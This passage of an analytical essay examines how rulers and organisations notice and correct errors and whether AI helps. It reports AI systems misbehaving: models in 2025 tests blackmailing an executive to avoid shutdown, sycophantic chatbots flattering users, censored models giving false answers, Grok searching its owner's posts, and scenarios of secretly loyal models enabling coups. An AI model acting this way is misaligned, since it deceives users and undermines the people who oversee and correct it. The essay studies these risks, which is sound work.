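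Financial rewards seem to have worked better. People who expose fraud against the American government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% elsewhere. The two groups of companies differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards can also attract false accusations, and they work only when someone can put a price on the harm, so they would not reward anyone for preventing a foolish war.

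### Independent statistics offices

In 2007, Argentina's government took control of the country's statistics and replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites over the next few years and found inflation of about 20% a year, while the government reported about 8%. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, inflation measured from online prices was much closer to the official figures, so his method probably doesn't explain the gap in Argentina.

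The government also fined private economists who published higher estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine, then began publishing an average of those estimates every month. Competing centres of power therefore kept a more accurate figure public, but the official figure remained unreliable until a new president took office in 2015 and rebuilt the statistics office.

Legal independence doesn't always protect the people who produce official statistics. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics office from 2010, reported a much larger government deficit for 2009 than earlier officials had. The European Union's statistics agency accepted his figures, but Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and a court convicted him in 2017 for sending them without his board's approval. His prosecution gives later heads of such offices good reason to be wary, as McEntarfer's dismissal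 did for the next US commissioner. Independence is more secure when outsiders can check the figures.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A leader who wants criticism can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred plan. Nobody should hold the criticism against him, because providing it is his job. Studies of business decisions have found that groups tend to do better with a devil's advocate than when they rely on an expert's plan alone.

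The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. Small groups discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. In some groups one member really disagreed with the others, and in some a member argued against them because the researchers had openly asked that person to. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

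One explanation is that people discount an argument when they know the speaker doesn't believe it. A role-player also risks nothing by speaking, so the others learn little from his persistence. During the Vietnam War, George Ball sincerely opposed escalation inside President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate, which made it easier to hear him out without changing course.

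These experiments used strangers in short discussions, where dissent could not harm anyone's career. In a real office, a sincere critic may stay silent, and then an appointed one is better than none. Managers can do better still by hiring people who already disagree with one another and protecting them when they say so. Nemeth's other work suggests that dissenters can improve a group's thinking even when they are wrong, because others then consider more of the evidence.

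### What authority does better

Some emergencies leave no time for open discussion. That is a good argument for concentrated authority, but a poor one for authority that nobody can take back. A pilot whose engine is on fire can't hold a vote, but he has to answer for his decisions after he lands. The Roman republic dealt with emergencies by appointing a dictator, usually for no more than six months, after which he gave up his powers.

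Authority also helps people act together. In 1955, 83% of Swedish voters rejected switching from driving on the left to driving on the right. Parliament later decided on the change anyway, and in September 1967 the whole country switched on the same morning. No driver could have done this alone, and letting each region experiment in Dewey's manner would have killed people. But Sweden remained a democracy throughout, so voters could have punished the politicians if the change had gone badly.

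Most warnings are wrong, and investigating them takes time and money. Suppose the retail chain's staff raise 1,000 alarms a year, of which ten concern serious faults. If the manager stopped work for every alarm, she would never finish anything. Somebody has to decide which alarms to pursue and end the discussion when the evidence is good enough. If the manager has this power, she may also use it to end discussions about her own mistakes. She could reduce this risk by letting someone outside her project choose a few of the rejected alarms at random and check them.

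Some dissenters don't want the truth to come out. A tobacco company's internal memo from 1969 described doubt as the company's product, because doubt was the best way to compete with the evidence that smoking was dangerous. The industry used free speech to delay a correction that scientists had already made. A ruler who believed the scientists could have banned tobacco advertising immediately, but one who owned tobacco farms could have silenced them. In the United States, lawsuits eventually forced the companies to release millions of internal documents.

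Voters may also believe what they find pleasant. In 1988, more than half of the strong Democrats in a national survey said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, although it had fallen from about 13% to 4%. Bénabou's model may explain why such beliefs are common. A single vote hardly ever changes an election, so a comforting mistake has almost no consequences for the voter who makes it, but the whole country suffers if millions of people make it.

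Voters may also punish politicians for events that politicians can't control. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that shark attacks in New Jersey in 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in beach towns, though other researchers dispute the finding. *Democratic Group Cognition* cites their work alongside that of Jason Brennan, who would give better-informed citizens more political power. Such citizens might judge a tax reform more accurately, but someone would have to decide who counts as well informed, and a government could use that decision to exclude the people most likely to notice its mistakes. For example, a written test on forestry might well have excluded the women who collected firewood in India and Nepal.

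## Would AI tell rulers the truth?

Parliaments, newspapers and auditors can force leaders to face bad news, but many rulers won't tolerate them. AI might keep such rulers well informed anyway. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating all information and power in one place was the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, and that AI could turn it into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). As Farrell restates their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), AI that learns from what people in a dictatorship say and report will also learn their evasions.

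### Replacing the frightened subordinate

Suppose the retail chain connects an AI system to its tills, warehouse scanners and delivery records. Every night, the system compares what customers ordered with what arrived, and it soon shows that one order in fifty is missing. The readings go straight to the leadership, as they did with China's automated pollution monitors, so no tester has to dare to report the problem and no middle manager can reduce it to "minor data issues".

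The political scientist Margaret Roberts makes a similar point about surveillance in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Governments have to rely on human informants and analysts whose aims may differ from their own, and machines could reduce that dependence. A ruler could have a model read millions of messages instead of asking local officials whether people are content.

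AI might also make better advisers. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers choose mediocre advisers because able ones are more likely to betray them. If an adviser were perfectly perceptive and impossible to bribe, the ruler would take precautions only when she needed them and would never fall, so she would have no reason to prefer a mediocre one.

Probably no one can build such an adviser. Even if the AI itself can't be bribed, a rival can bribe the engineer who writes its instructions. To guard against this, the ruler needs a second engineer who is skilled enough to detect tampering, and therefore skilled enough to do it. The ruler then faces the same choice between loyalty and competence when choosing technical staff.

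The AI might also act against her without a rival's help. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers handled email at a fictional firm. Many of them tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the tests can't show how often models would attempt blackmail in a real office. Even so, the results mean a ruler can't assume her AI adviser is loyal.

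### Data that fear has changed

Farrell argues that machine learning can't solve a problem that is basically political. When a statistic affects officials' careers, they manipulate it, and a model trained on it learns the manipulated version. He also expects biased systems to do more damage under dictatorships. If a model sends police to a district, they record more offences there, and the model then sends them back. In an open society, a journalist or a court may break this cycle, but few people in a dictatorship can safely criticise the model.

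This objection is strongest when fear changes what the data contain. What people post about the government, for example, depends heavily on who might read it. But a camera records a face equally well whatever the person thinks of the government. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by the economist David Yang and his colleagues, who found that Chinese companies gained an advantage in facial recognition from the surveillance data they received through their work for local police.

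Suppose the retail manager asks an AI model to summarise her staff's messages. The staff know she will see the summary, so the tester writes "minor data issues" and the model repeats it. She may trust the phrase more than she would if his boss had written it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, warn that automation can make false data look authoritative. They expect local officials to hide alerts when leaders want stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders want vigilance. They also expect the companies that sell the systems to overstate the systems' reliability.

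Officials can also interfere with a system directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, China gave people colour-coded health statuses that determined whether they could travel. In 2022, bank customers in Henan province tried to travel to protest after a corruption scandal put their savings at risk. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their codes red. Anyone in Beijing relying on the codes would have seen a health problem instead of a protest.

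*How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes private firms that detect sensitive words for Communist Party committees and government agencies, and also flood social media with propaganda. If another agency uses AI to measure opinion on the same sites, it may mistake that propaganda for public support.

### Yang's experiment with censorship models

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of Farrell's argument. As Farrell describes the study, Yang collected 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. With these, he approximated how Chinese censors use machine learning and tested how well AI recognises sensitive posts when it is trained on posts by people who censor themselves.

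Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased. The loss was greatest during political crises. Adding more data from Chinese social media barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly.

A made-up example shows why crises are so difficult. Suppose people in a repressive country would write 1,000 critical posts a day if they were free to, 100 about local officials and 900 about the national leader. Under repression, they write only the 100 about local officials. A model trained on these posts catches 90 of them, so it looks accurate. Then a crisis begins and people post all 1,000. The model still catches 90 of the posts about local officials, but only a fifth of the unfamiliar posts about the leader, or 180. The same model now catches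 27% of critical posts instead of 90%.

Ten times as much data from ordinary days wouldn't help, because it would still contain no posts about the leader. If training on posts from abroad enabled the model to recognise half of the posts about the leader, it would catch 54%.

The experiment tested AI as a censor, not as a ruler's informant. A filter that misses new kinds of criticism leaves them online, where the ruler can read them. But a model that measured public opinion would probably miss them too, and its results would show people as calm until the crisis began, when the information would be too late to be much use.

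Posts in a crisis aren't always sincere either. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes an earlier summary in which Yang wrote that people reveal their true preferences during crises. Kuran's model suggests this is only partly right, because some people who prefer the government will join the opposition once it seems to be winning.

### How much free countries' data helps

Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that governments that keep subversive writing off their own internet can collect it from democracies and use it to train AI censors. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, sees less value in such data. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay in a Carnegie Endowment series, he argues that people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western sites. AI therefore does the first scan, and human censors still decide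 the ambiguous cases.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. The system was good at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, but its decisions often differed from those of human censors. Such a system may be more useful for identifying who is talking to whom than for understanding what they mean.

Newer language models probably have less trouble recognising dissent, because developers train them on text from around the world. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes Chinese models that often refuse questions about sensitive topics or give false answers, but sometimes answer correctly. These models evidently contain information that their developers trained them to suppress. But old or foreign text can't show what people in Henan think this month, which is what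 a ruler most needs to know.

### Finding enemies and measuring discontent

Anastasopoulos and Lian think even much better AI will leave rulers with a dilemma. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police will create new enemies if they act on every alert, but they will miss some real threats if they set a stricter standard.

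Some errors will always remain, but the claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. If better AI raised accuracy to 99.99%, there would be only about 100 false alarms. A second check on everyone flagged could achieve the same with 99% accuracy, provided its errors were independent of the first system's. Independence is hard to achieve if both systems read the same cautious posts.

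A ruler who only wants to know how many people are unhappy doesn't have to identify them. Suppose 30% are unhappy, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the unhappy people and 80% of the happy ones. It labels 38% of people as unhappy (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). A ruler who knows the model's error rates can work back to the true figure: (0.38 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

Now suppose fear makes unhappy people choose their words more carefully, and the model correctly labels only 40% of them. It labels 26% of people as unhappy. If the ruler makes the same correction as before, she concludes that only 10% are unhappy. To find out that the error rate has changed, she would have to compare the model's results with the views of people who feel safe enough to be honest.

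Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) call the evidence from China ambiguous in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, especially in Xinjiang, where the state closely monitors Uyghurs. But the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a rising number of protests, though there might have been even more without surveillance. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may help newer autocracies most, because these regimes can buy ready-made systems instead of spending decades building networks of informants.

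Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, seized land and demolished homes. Better information would do little to correct these problems if officials already know about them and have decided to tolerate them.

### How chatbots become yes-men

A model can also flatter the person who consults it, whatever the quality of its data. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise in much the same way as Prendergast's yes-men. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the better one. From these choices they build a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

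P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then adjust the chatbot to give answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose people choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time when two answers are equally accurate. Agreement is then worth about 0.41 points. If people often can't tell which answer is right, accuracy might be worth only 0.30. A wrong answer that agrees with the user would then score 0.11 more than a right answer that doesn't.

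People would prefer the wrong answer only about 53% of the time, but training can make the model give it much more often. In a standard version of the method, full optimisation multiplies the odds of giving one answer rather than another by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between the two answers' scores and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.05 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give the agreeable wrong one about nine times in ten afterwards.

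In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found such a preference in real data. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

OpenAI saw the effect in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It released the update after standard tests and trials with users looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

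Developers can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke it, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with an earlier model to under 6% with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Users often make flattery easy by revealing the answer they want. The tester had to guess the manager's opinion from a remark in a meeting, but a chatbot can infer it from a question like "The software is ready, isn't it?" The manager would do better to give the model the trial results and ask what they show, without mentioning the September launch. Her opinion is harder to hide if the model can also read her old emails.

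### Users who feel they are right

In a 2025 paper on AI flattery and its effects on users, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon compared how 11 leading models and people answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

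The experiments involved personal quarrels, and nobody had to admit to a failed policy. They also measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, which may differ from what people did later. Still, a leader has even more reason to want reassurance, since she could lose her job by admitting a mistake. If users prefer models that flatter them, companies competing for users have a reason to supply flattery, just as consultants do.

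Having several advisers gives little protection if they all use the same model. The retail manager may ask five department heads about the launch and take their agreement as strong evidence. But if they all asked the same chatbot and told it that she wanted to go ahead, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion.

### Governments' influence on answers

In 2023, China issued rules requiring generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibiting content that harms the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five from the United States. Pan and Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model.

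When the researchers asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–2.8% |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models tested. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models, so the evidence on refusals is more consistent than the evidence on errors.

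Chinese training data could explain part of the difference. Models from both countries refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the difference. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the four and came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that the model also had academic origins and that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

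Governments can also influence models they don't regulate. *State media control influences large language models (2026)*, a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese rather than English. According to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, state-linked Chinese writing appears in the models' training data and can influence their answers. The article also reports similar patterns across 37 countries. A Chinese official who consulted an American chatbot to escape domestic propaganda might therefore still encounter some of it.

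Models may even apply a country's speech restrictions to people outside it. Fortune (2026) reports on tests by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Researchers asked ten models, most of them American, to write political criticism, and sent the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones, though refusal rates varied widely between models.

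A ruler could keep an uncensored model for herself, just as some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. This would solve the problem of refusals. But she would need someone to build the model and decide how it should answer questions about her record, and that person would have the same reasons as other subordinates to be careful about criticising her.

### Owners' influence on answers

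Companies can shape a chatbot's answers without any government telling them to. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The employee had apparently tried to please Musk by hiding criticism of him. Outsiders exposed the instruction because they could get the chatbot to reveal it.

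In another case that July, a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering when users asked for its opinion on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. No employee had to tell it to do this. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company might have said. The company changed its instructions to prevent this.

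Pressure can also come from customers. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order directing US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) argues that the order pushes companies to conform to his administration's ideology. Accuracy and neutrality are sensible requirements for an adviser, but the government judges whether a model meets them, so a company that wants a federal contract has a reason to guess which answers officials will consider neutral.

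### Where the ruler's wishes still decide

AI is most useful for helping people notice and report faults. Sensors can detect missing orders or polluted air that nobody has mentioned, and a direct connection can send the readings to the ruler without going through officials who would soften them. Even this depends partly on the ruler, who decides what to measure and whether to punish officials who tamper with the data. AI is much less useful for finding out what frightened people think, since they can hide their views from a machine as well as from an official.

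AI can also help a leader who has honest doubts about a report. The retail manager distrusts the tester because he preferred another supplier, but she might accept a log of every lost order that he could not alter. But if she rejects his results because she wants to launch in September, she can reject the log too, or call the AI biased.

A ruler can also keep asking an AI model the same question until she gets an answer she likes. If the model gives that answer one time in ten, and each answer is independent, she has a 65% chance of getting it at least once in ten tries. A human adviser who was asked the same question ten times might object or tell someone else.

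This limits what better information can achieve. If each of the four steps succeeds half the time, independently of the others, a ruler corrects about 6% of her errors. If AI made noticing and reporting each succeed 95% of the time, she would correct about 23%. If she still believed only half of what she heard and acted on only half of what she believed, even perfect noticing and reporting would raise this only to 25%.

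The retail chain could do better by sending the system's findings to the board and the manager at the same time, and by preventing her from changing the system's instructions. The board could then stop the launch even if she ignored the evidence. A dictator who wanted the same protection against her own mistakes would have to give someone else the power to overrule her.

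## What AI-enabled power concentration would do to error correction

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using AI to gain control over major political and economic decisions. Few dictators would give anyone the power to overrule them, but many have had to listen to people whose help they needed. Ceaușescu, for example, fell when his army changed sides. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and clerks, a ruler could ignore the people who do it now.

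### The argument from dispensable people

One can set the argument out as follows:

1. Rulers have had to correct some of their errors because they needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse orders, leak secrets or leave.
2. AI could do much of this work, and whoever controls it could train it not to refuse.
3. Rulers with such AI would survive errors that would once have removed them.
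4. They, or AI systems acting for them, could stay in control for a very long time.
5. Some of their errors could therefore go uncorrected for a very long time.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, makes a version of this argument in *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. She points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable.

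Suppose each person on a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If the project needs 5,000 people, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 50 people, the chance falls to about 5%.

Needing people has never reliably restrained rulers. Mao needed peasants to grow grain, but his officials could take it by force, and millions starved before he changed course. Fear can also keep thousands of people quiet at once, as it did at Nokia, so their chances of speaking up are not fully independent. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that some rulers have changed course, or fallen, because people they needed refused to cooperate.

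### Coups, money and confusion

Hadshar describes three ways in which AI could concentrate power. People could use it to seize power deliberately, it could make governments depend on a few AI companies for money, or it could leave the public unable to understand what is happening. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, she says that her colleague Tom Davidson considers deliberate seizures more central than she does, although he takes the other two seriously.

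A head of state could seize power by having military AI trained to obey her personally instead of the law, and later cancelling an election. The head of an AI company could do it by making a model secretly loyal to him and having it build the same loyalty into its successors. If governments and armies then bought those models, he could one day take control of them. He might not need many machines, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by convincing the rest of the army that they had already won.

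AI could weaken citizens without a coup if governments came to depend on it for revenue. Hadshar compares AI to oil, which she says provides roughly 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, which would give other established democracies reason for optimism. Another possible explanation is that most of Norway's revenue still comes from elsewhere, whereas AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. In Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model of press freedom, oil income makes censorship more attractive to a ruler, and income from AI would have the same effect.

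Elections might continue under these conditions. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, party officials choose candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that developed the systems. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the most generous payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A government could lose such an election without any change in the decisions that matter most, so the country would pass Popper's removal test only formally.

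The public may also fail to notice what is happening. In a fictional scenario from *Extreme power concentration*, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council using AI from one of the companies forecasts economic collapse. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers, made by the same two companies, get answers defending the merger, and the president gives up. Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that people already expect a chatbot to be biased about its maker. Hadshar replied that people have learned to believe much of what they read online, and that events may soon move too fast for journalists or judges to follow without AI.

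Coups and economic dependence mainly prevent people from acting on an error they know about, while confusion prevents them from noticing it or believing reports of it. Hadshar worries most about combinations of these, because people who don't understand what is happening can't organise against it. She acknowledges that this part of her argument is speculative. Better AI could also help people check facts.

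### A ruler who knows everything

Suppose an AI system gives a ruler every relevant fact, she believes them all, and nobody can remove her. This case leaves out the flattery and censored data that might mislead a real ruler. Errors can then survive only at the fourth step, when she decides whether to act.

Suppose a ruler orders the country's farms to plant a new kind of wheat. If the crop fails and she loses revenue, she will go back to the old kind at once. She would never cut grain planting during a famine, as Mao's government did in 1959, unless she wanted people to starve.

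Now suppose that the wheat grows well but needs a pesticide that poisons villages downstream. She knows exactly how many people are ill. In a simple model, she bans the pesticide if

L + wH + pV > C

L is what she loses directly from the poisoning, such as labour. H is the harm to the villagers, and w is how much she cares about it. p is the extra risk of losing power if she does nothing, and V is what power is worth to her. C is what she would give up by changing course, including her pride.

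Let L = 2, H = 100, w = 0.05, p = 0.1, V = 50 and C = 10. The left side, L + wH + pV, is 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, which is greater than C, so she bans the pesticide. If AI soldiers and police make her impossible to remove, p becomes zero, the left side falls to 7, and she lets the poisoning continue. If machines also do the villagers' work, she loses nothing when the villagers fall ill, so L becomes zero too and the left side falls to 5. More information wouldn't change her decision, because she already knows every number.

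A ruler who cared four times as much (w = 0.2) would ban the pesticide even if nobody could remove her, so the villagers' lives depend on the ruler's character. *Extreme power concentration* suggests that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers may stop caring about others' interests when those become inconvenient. It allows that some people might take power reluctantly and use it well.

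### Mistakes about what is worth pursuing

The ruler could reply that her pesticide policy is no mistake, since it does what she wants. Her critics would say she wants the wrong thing. Wanting the wrong thing differs from an error of fact, because she could be right about every consequence of her policy and still give the villagers too little weight.

*Extreme power concentration* asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A perfectly informed Roman emperor would have known how many slaves died in his silver mines, and he might still have thought the silver was worth it. Facts would have corrected some of his beliefs, such as the idea that some people are slaves by nature, but he could not have learned from the number of deaths how much the slaves' lives mattered.

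People have often changed their minds on ethical questions because someone argued with them, refused to cooperate or showed that another way of life was possible. Nobody could force a ruler who can't be removed to consider any of this, though she might do so willingly and be persuaded. She might even think harder about ethics than a busy elected politician does. But if she listened only to those who shared her views, she would hear from fewer kinds of people.

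Even if there are no moral truths, as some philosophers hold, a ruler could be mistaken about what she would want after further thought, and the values of the people she rules would have no effect on policy.

Perfect knowledge of the present would also not reveal how untried policies would work. If one government ran every school in the world the same way, nobody could discover a better method by comparing schools in different countries. Even a curious ruler would have to let people do things differently in order to learn from them.

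A ruler who was secure in power could be better informed in some ways. She would lack the reasons that less secure rulers in Egorov and Sonin's models have for avoiding able advisers and censoring the press. *Extreme power concentration* similarly argues that a leader who was certain to stay in power would gain nothing by torturing dissidents, though she might do it out of spite or fanaticism. People under such a ruler might be free to report every fault but still be unable to make her fix any.

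### How long errors could last

Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Many errors have ended when the people who protected them died or lost power, as when Lysenko lost his hold over Soviet biology after Khrushchev fell. An AI system that went on applying a dead ruler's values would remove this chance of correction.

Foreign rivals have also ended regimes. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A government that controlled the whole world would have no such rivals. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement about who controls what, although nobody knows whether this is technically possible.

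She is rightly sceptical of claims that anything will last forever. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To last that long, it would need to be far more stable than any past dictatorship, surviving technical faults, disputes among its leaders and changes of heart. But it could do enormous harm in far less time. The Great Leap famine killed most of its victims within two years.

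### Rivals, citizens and slow institutions

Some errors would still have physical consequences. A ruler can't make a badly designed power station work by ordering it to. But if AI made her rich enough, she could build five bad power stations and stay in office, which is the kind of power Deutsch described. Rival states would punish more of her errors, but mainly those that weakened her economy or army. If she no longer needed the poisoned villagers, a rival might gain no advantage over her by treating its own villagers better.

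AI could also strengthen citizens. In the interview extracts that Qureshi published, Hadshar says that AI might help the majority coordinate faster and become more powerful than ever. Manual workers might also gain bargaining power for a while if AI replaces office workers first, and voters could use that time to strengthen institutions. But AI tools that help citizens organise protests could also help plotters organise a coup, and the richest companies and governments will probably have better models, more data and more computing power than the public.

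Citizens also have rights that don't depend on their work. Retired people pay less tax than workers and can't strike, but they still vote, and politicians seek their support. Hadshar answers that most of the world's people don't live in democracies, and that she doesn't want to depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI. Her answer is weaker for countries where courts and elections work, because someone would have to disable those institutions first.

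Institutions may also keep change slow enough for people to respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming lead.

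This is a good reason to doubt that a company could secretly build a robot army within months. It is less reassuring about slower routes, such as a president making military AI personally loyal over ten years while buying it from several competing companies. Slow institutions can also hurry when they are frightened, and Hadshar worries that when war threatens, an army that has bought little AI will have had little practice in checking it. Kapoor and colleagues themselves think institutions need serious reform.

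Reforms that check one group can strengthen another. Auditors who look for secret loyalties make it harder for a company to seize power, but they might also find and remove a hidden safeguard that the company added to its models to stop a government from misusing them. More government control over AI companies carries a similar risk.

### Letting outsiders into AI companies

AI companies already control a powerful technology that few outsiders can inspect. In September 2026, after autonomous systems made by OpenAI had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

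Anthropic has begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can make them redact some sensitive findings.

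METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which redacted almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

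*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the possibility of a higher figure, the uncertainty that mattered most to a reader worried about the threshold.

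METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A subordinate afraid of his superiors might have kept that to himself. METR could also say where redactions affected its conclusions, so readers knew that something was missing, unlike a manager who reads "minor data issues". They still couldn't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said could plausibly be read in several ways.

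OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the methods meant to control them, and that these staff may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

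NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting things their managers would dislike. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but judged that it gave less access than promised.

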